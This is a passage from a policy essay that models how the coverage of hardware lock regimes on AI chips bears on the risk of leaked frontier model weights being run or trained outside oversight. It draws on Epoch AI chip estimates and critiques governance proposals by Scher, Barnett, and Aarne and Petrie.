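The Grok 4 row uses Epoch AI's estimate that training this xAI model took about 5 × 10^26 operations, the most of any run whose size Epoch knew when it published the figure. The row also uses an assumed speed of 30% of the chips' 8-bit peak. At that speed, the 200,000 H100e left outside at 99% coverage could repeat the run in about seven weeks. At 99.9% coverage, the remaining chips would need 16 months, and at 99.99% about 13 years.

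Each extra nine of coverage, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes a secret training run ten times slower, if the outside chips are close enough together to train a model at all. It also removes nine-tenths of the copies of a model that could run on outside chips, but the remaining copies run as fast as before. A thief who needs only one copy is unaffected unless the thief's own chips are among those removed.

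### Why the last percent is hard to prove

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Agreements with these five companies would cover that share if all their chips could enforce the lock. The remaining 5.8 million H100 equivalents would still be more than three times OpenAI's fleet.

A regime that covered only the chips frontier developers use would do worse. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The remaining chips run workloads such as recommendation systems and smaller companies' models, but they could also run a leaked frontier model.

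Researchers have made good progress in finding large sites using public information. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing power at only 86 sites. Adding one site of that size raises coverage noticeably, but near the end of the search, inspectors would be looking for small clusters that each make up less than a millionth of the world stock.

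They would also have trouble knowing how close they were to full coverage, because nobody knows the exact size of the total chip stock. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have wide ranges. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, whereas Epoch AI's revenue-based model gives 2.54 million. The difference is more than a million H100e, over five times what 99% coverage would leave outside the lock.

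Inspectors with access to chipmakers' records could estimate the total number of chips much more accurately than outside researchers. But to support a claim of 99.9% coverage, they would need to know that total to within about 0.1%, after accounting for smuggled chips, scrapped chips and chips falsely reported as scrapped.

Epoch AI's world total, the figure usually used, excludes gaming cards, chips for self-driving cars, and Nvidia's data-centre chips from before 2022. A regime could cover 99% of this total and still miss most of the machines that can hold a small model.

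### Protecting keys or chasing chips?

Outside hardware matters only if somebody has the weights in plaintext. For a given party over a given period:

risk = *q* × *r*

Here *q* is the chance that the party gets a plaintext copy, and *r* is the chance that a party with a copy also has enough outside hardware for its purpose. Scher writes that automating forbidden AI research would likewise require both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model under most plausible regimes.

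The risk is the product of the two chances, so halving either one halves the risk. A regime should spend its next dollar on whichever chance that dollar would cut by the larger proportion. Two invented cases show how this rule can favour either approach.

In the first case, a criminal group wants one running copy to help with cyberattacks. Suppose the group has a 10% chance of getting the weights (*q*) and, at 99% coverage, a 90% chance of finding a suitable server (*r*), so the risk is 9%. Raising coverage to 99.9% still leaves enough uncovered chips to run 8,000 copies, so *r* might fall only to 85% and the risk to 8.5%. Spending the same money on better key protection would cut the risk to 4.5% if it halved *q*.

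Price wouldn't deter this group for long. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia launched a complete server with eight A100s in 2020 at a list price of $199,000.

In the second case, a government that has signed the agreement wants to secretly run about 140,000 coding agents, which would take 100,000 H200s. Suppose there is an 80% chance (*q*) that it kept a plaintext copy of the weights from before the agreement, and a 50% chance (*r*) that it could assemble the chips at 99% coverage. The risk is then 40%. Better key protection wouldn't protect a copy made earlier, so it might cut *q* only to 75% and the risk to 37.5%. Coverage of 99.9% would leave 20,000 H100e uncovered worldwide, too few for the project. If *r* fell to 5%, to allow for a mistake in the count, the risk would be 4%.

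| Case | Risk at first | After spending on keys | After spending on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group, one copy | 9% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| Government, 140,000 agents | 40% | 37.5% | 4% |

In the government's case, coverage reduces risk by 36 percentage points and key protection reduces it by 2.5, so coverage would be the better purchase even if it cost 14 times as much.

The high value of *q* for a government is realistic. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. A developer could also take a copy out of secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could.

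A foreign intelligence agency may also have a high *q*, but for a different reason. Scher doubts that AI companies' security could withstand well-resourced states. Better security can reduce that danger, so spending on keys may be worthwhile against a foreign state even if it does little against the developer's own government.

Once somebody posts the weights online, *q* is close to 100% for every party that wants them, and spending on keys can no longer help with that model. Barnett thinks it could then be effectively impossible to stop people from using the model if it is small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster.

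### Whose chips are outside?

Worldwide coverage is an average, so it doesn't show whether all of one country's chips are covered and none of another's are. A treaty partner cares about how many uncovered chips each party that might misuse the weights could access.

The table compares two regimes that each cover 90% of a stock of 20 million H100e. In both, 72% of the stock is in the United States and about 10% is in China, as Epoch AI estimates.

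| Regime | Outside in the US | Outside in China | Outside elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone joins except China | 0 | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| Every country leaves out a tenth | 1,440,000 | 200,000 | 360,000 |

An American government worried about a secret Chinese project would much prefer the second regime, which leaves China with a tenth as much hardware outside the lock, while a Chinese government worried about the United States would prefer the first. The two governments could agree on a worldwide coverage target of 90% and still disagree about whether a regime that met it was safe.

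Smuggled chips raise the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100e of chips into China. If those were the only chips outside the lock, coverage would be almost 97%. But they would all be in one country, and if they were H100s, they could hold more than 80,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

A country can also use chips outside its borders. Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers can generally rent foreign cloud computing legally. A spy agency might run a stolen model on rented chips for as long as the chips' owner didn't check. It couldn't rely on them in an open dispute, because the host country could cut off access. Inspectors should therefore count rented chips when assessing the risk of a covert operation, but not the risk that a country openly abandons the agreement.

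If a country openly leaves the regime, its participating chips would have to be counted too, because a government that controls the buildings could try to remove the chips' protections. Licences that expire would help. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that chips check in periodically with an oversight authority and lose some of their capabilities if they miss the deadline. Chips can verify such a licence offline, so this could work even at a military site with no network connection. If the mechanism resists tampering, a country that leaves can't simply add its participating chips to its stock of non-participating ones.

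Averages also hide the fact that the parties best able to steal weights often have the most hardware. With several parties, and assuming their chances are independent, the total risk is:

1 − (1 − *q*₁*r*₁)(1 − *q*₂*r*₂) … (1 − *q*ₙ*r*ₙ)

Suppose a state has a 20% chance of getting the weights and a 90% chance of having the hardware, while a small criminal group's chances are 2% and 10%. The total risk is about 18%, nearly all of it from the state. Using the average chances for both parties, 11% and 50%, would give about 11% and underestimate the risk by about two-fifths.

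The distribution of the outside chips also matters. If 10,000 owners each have 20 H100e in A100s, none of them can train a large model, but each can run eight copies of a leaked one. If one owner has all 200,000 H100e, a leaked model can be run from only one place, but that owner has as much computing power as the world's largest AI data centre had in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. A regime mainly concerned with secret training should therefore look for concentrations of chips, while one concerned with single copies has to consider the number of owners.

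### What happens as new chips join

Coverage would improve over time if every new chip participated, because new chips would soon outnumber old ones. According to Epoch AI, sales have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the total stock would grow at roughly the same rate, and today's chips would make up about 40% of it after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three.

The next table starts with 20 million H100e and assumes that none of it participates. This is the strict view of a treaty partner who doesn't trust today's security features to withstand the government hosting the chips. The table ignores wear for now. Its last column assumes that 5% of new production doesn't participate.

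| Years | World stock | Outside if all new chips join | Outside if 5% of new chips don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 20 million (100%) | 20 million (100%) |
| 1 | 50 million | 20 million (40%) | 21.5 million (43%) |
| 2 | 125 million | 20 million (16%) | 25.3 million (20%) |
| 3 | 313 million | 20 million (6%) | 34.6 million (11%) |

If a share *s* of new production stays outside, the uncovered share after *t* years is:

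*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ 2.5^*t*

With *s* at 5%, coverage rises from zero to 89% in three years, but the amount of uncovered hardware grows by almost three-quarters. The uncovered share can't fall below 5%, however long the regime lasts.

Five percent is a plausible assumption. A regime without China would start close to that level, because Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2026 to be just under 4% of Nvidia's.

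A more lenient regime could accept Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips as they are. It would begin with about 6.3 million H100e outside, which would be 13% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 2% after three. But Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei would all have to start selling only participating chips on the first day.

A one-year delay would add more computing capacity outside the lock than a small leak would. If manufacturers need one more year before their new chips can participate, the outside stock grows from 20 million to 50 million H100e. That increase is twice what a 5% leak would add in three years. Redesigning the leading accelerators could take several years, so "today" in the model should be the day the first participating generation ships.

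These shares also depend on the stock of chips continuing to grow quickly. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the old chips would be 67% of the stock after one year, 44% after two and 30% after three. Growth has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023, and there are signs of a further slowdown, though Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI says that spending on AI data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and that nothing guarantees rapid growth after 2026.

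Old chips' share of the total capacity to run agents shrinks faster. At the 4.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found, today's chips would account for 22% of that capacity after one year and 1% after three. That is reassuring for a country worried about being outnumbered by a rival's agents, but the old chips could still hold as many copies of the model as they can today.

The number of existing chips falls only as they wear out. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. Most of today's chips are young because sales have grown so fast. About 94% of them would still be working in three years if every chip lasted exactly six years, but none would be if every chip lasted only three.

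The longer figure is safer for planning, since someone who can't buy newer chips has a strong reason to keep old ones running. When a big cloud company sells its retired A100s, they may also pass from an owner inspectors know to one they don't. Unless the old chips are certified as destroyed, replacing them could make the stock of chips outside the lock harder to find without making it much smaller.

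### Is it enough to govern new chips?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that hardware governance only has to cover "the margin of new compute", not every chip, because the ungoverned share declines as participating chips spread. The paper compares this to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the phase-out of leaded petrol, both of which allowed long transitions while new production met stricter standards. It treats smuggling as a residual risk to manage with export controls, chip tracking and inspections.

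The model supports the claim about shares. If the danger is that an outsider could build a workforce of agents to rival everyone else's, governing new chips works well, because the old chips soon make up a small share of the total. This approach also fits the paper's goals of creating a record of large training runs and making evasion more expensive. The paper compares hardware governance to a door lock, which is useful even though it doesn't stop every burglar.

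But the comparison with ozone is weak for leaked weights. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the amount of chemicals people release, so every tonne avoided helps. If one running copy of the weights can do serious harm, removing nine-tenths of the outside chips may not reduce that harm at all. The 20 million H100e already sold would remain a problem until they wore out or their owners brought them in.

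Smuggling can also move more chips than very high coverage would leave outside. The paper cites one network that used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice dismantled it. At about $27,000 a chip, that is nearly 6,000 chips, which is enough for more than 700 copies and three times what 99.99% coverage of the 2025 stock would have left outside.

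One of the paper's proposed rules would bind each highly capable model to approved running copies so that nobody could replicate it. New chips can enforce this rule on themselves, but that isn't enough, because they can't stop an old chip from running a plaintext copy.

### Are small leftovers tolerable?

Aarne and Petrie expect a census to miss some chips, but think it could reduce the unaccounted amount to a level comparable with other marginal sources, such as gaming cards. They worry little about the missed chips because the lock should keep powerful models away from their owners, which is also why they would exempt gaming cards.

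In the model, this argument supports a small *q* but gives little evidence about *r*. It is reasonable for petty criminals but weak for states, since a state that can extract a model from a single device may well have thousands of outside chips.

They give a second reason for tolerance, which doesn't depend on secrecy. Better algorithms let people do more with small amounts of hardware, but they also help those with large amounts. Actors with far more computing power should therefore stay ahead and be able to use their better models to build defences. On this view, a regime only has to govern an "ever-moving frontier" rather than enforce a fixed limit forever.

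This argument is the better one when the model leaked some time ago. At 99% coverage, participants have 99 times as much computing power as everyone else combined, and they can use newer models to find and repair the weaknesses an old one might exploit. The argument is less persuasive just after a leak, when the thief has the same model as the defenders. It also assumes that more computing power produces better defences in time, which is plausible for software bugs but far from certain for biological weapons.

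Aarne and Petrie are right to be reassured if safety depends on staying ahead, but not if some capabilities are too dangerous for anyone outside the regime to have. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, an outside stock that stayed the same size could do the equivalent of 27 times as much training after three years, although its share of the world's stock would have fallen to 6%.

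Under the proposal, an international body would monitor the thresholds and tighten the limits on non-participating clusters if small ones proved more dangerous than expected. But by then, any unregistered chips might be hard to find.

If gaming cards stay exempt, raising coverage of data-centre chips from 99.9% to 99.99% would do little to stop people from running single copies of a model, because they could use racks of gaming cards instead. The higher coverage could still help against large training runs.

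### Must inspectors watch virtually every cluster?

Scher calls for much more complete coverage. One proposed check would look for forbidden research by scanning all inputs and outputs of AI models on monitored chips. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, the check would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually all the relevant clusters. Scher reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring chips for forbidden experiments.

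The model gives the same result for any purpose that needs only a few copies. Judging by the model, inspectors probably couldn't meet the condition. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of under 8 H100e, although the paper doesn't analyse detection in depth. A cluster just below that size could consist of three eight-card A100 servers, each able to hold a trillion-parameter model. A search that found every cluster above the 8 H100e limit could still miss thousands of copies.

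Such clusters can also be used for AI research. Scher cites a 2025 study which found that developers had used less than 8 H100e to produce about half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A leaked model that can do AI research could therefore use a few undetectable servers to make later models cheaper to train.

Monitoring can be worthwhile even without near-complete coverage. A secret project might do its research on a small hidden cluster, but it would prefer to do the final training run in large, monitored data centres, which have most of the computing power. Inspectors there could check the training code for previously unseen methods, which would force the project to use only its own chips. In the model, coverage can create this kind of obstacle.

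Law can reduce the risk further by discouraging people who have both the weights and the hardware from running the models. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier AI research would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Criminalising the use of stolen models might have a similar effect, especially on companies and academics. It would do little to restrain a government that had decided to break the agreement.

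Barnett instead argues that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models rather than contain them afterwards, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, far more than running one. Existing models that weren't dangerous could then keep running, and small clusters wouldn't need monitoring. In the coverage model, this lowers the target from an impossible level to a demanding one, between 99.5% and 99.95% of a stock of 20 million, if the GPUs are H100s and one party holds all the outside chips.

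That advice has to come before anyone trains such a model. Barnett also warns that enough untracked chips could undermine a regime even if inspectors tracked most of the world's hardware, and that nobody knows how many that would take. The paper therefore recommends that governments start tracking chips now and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it.
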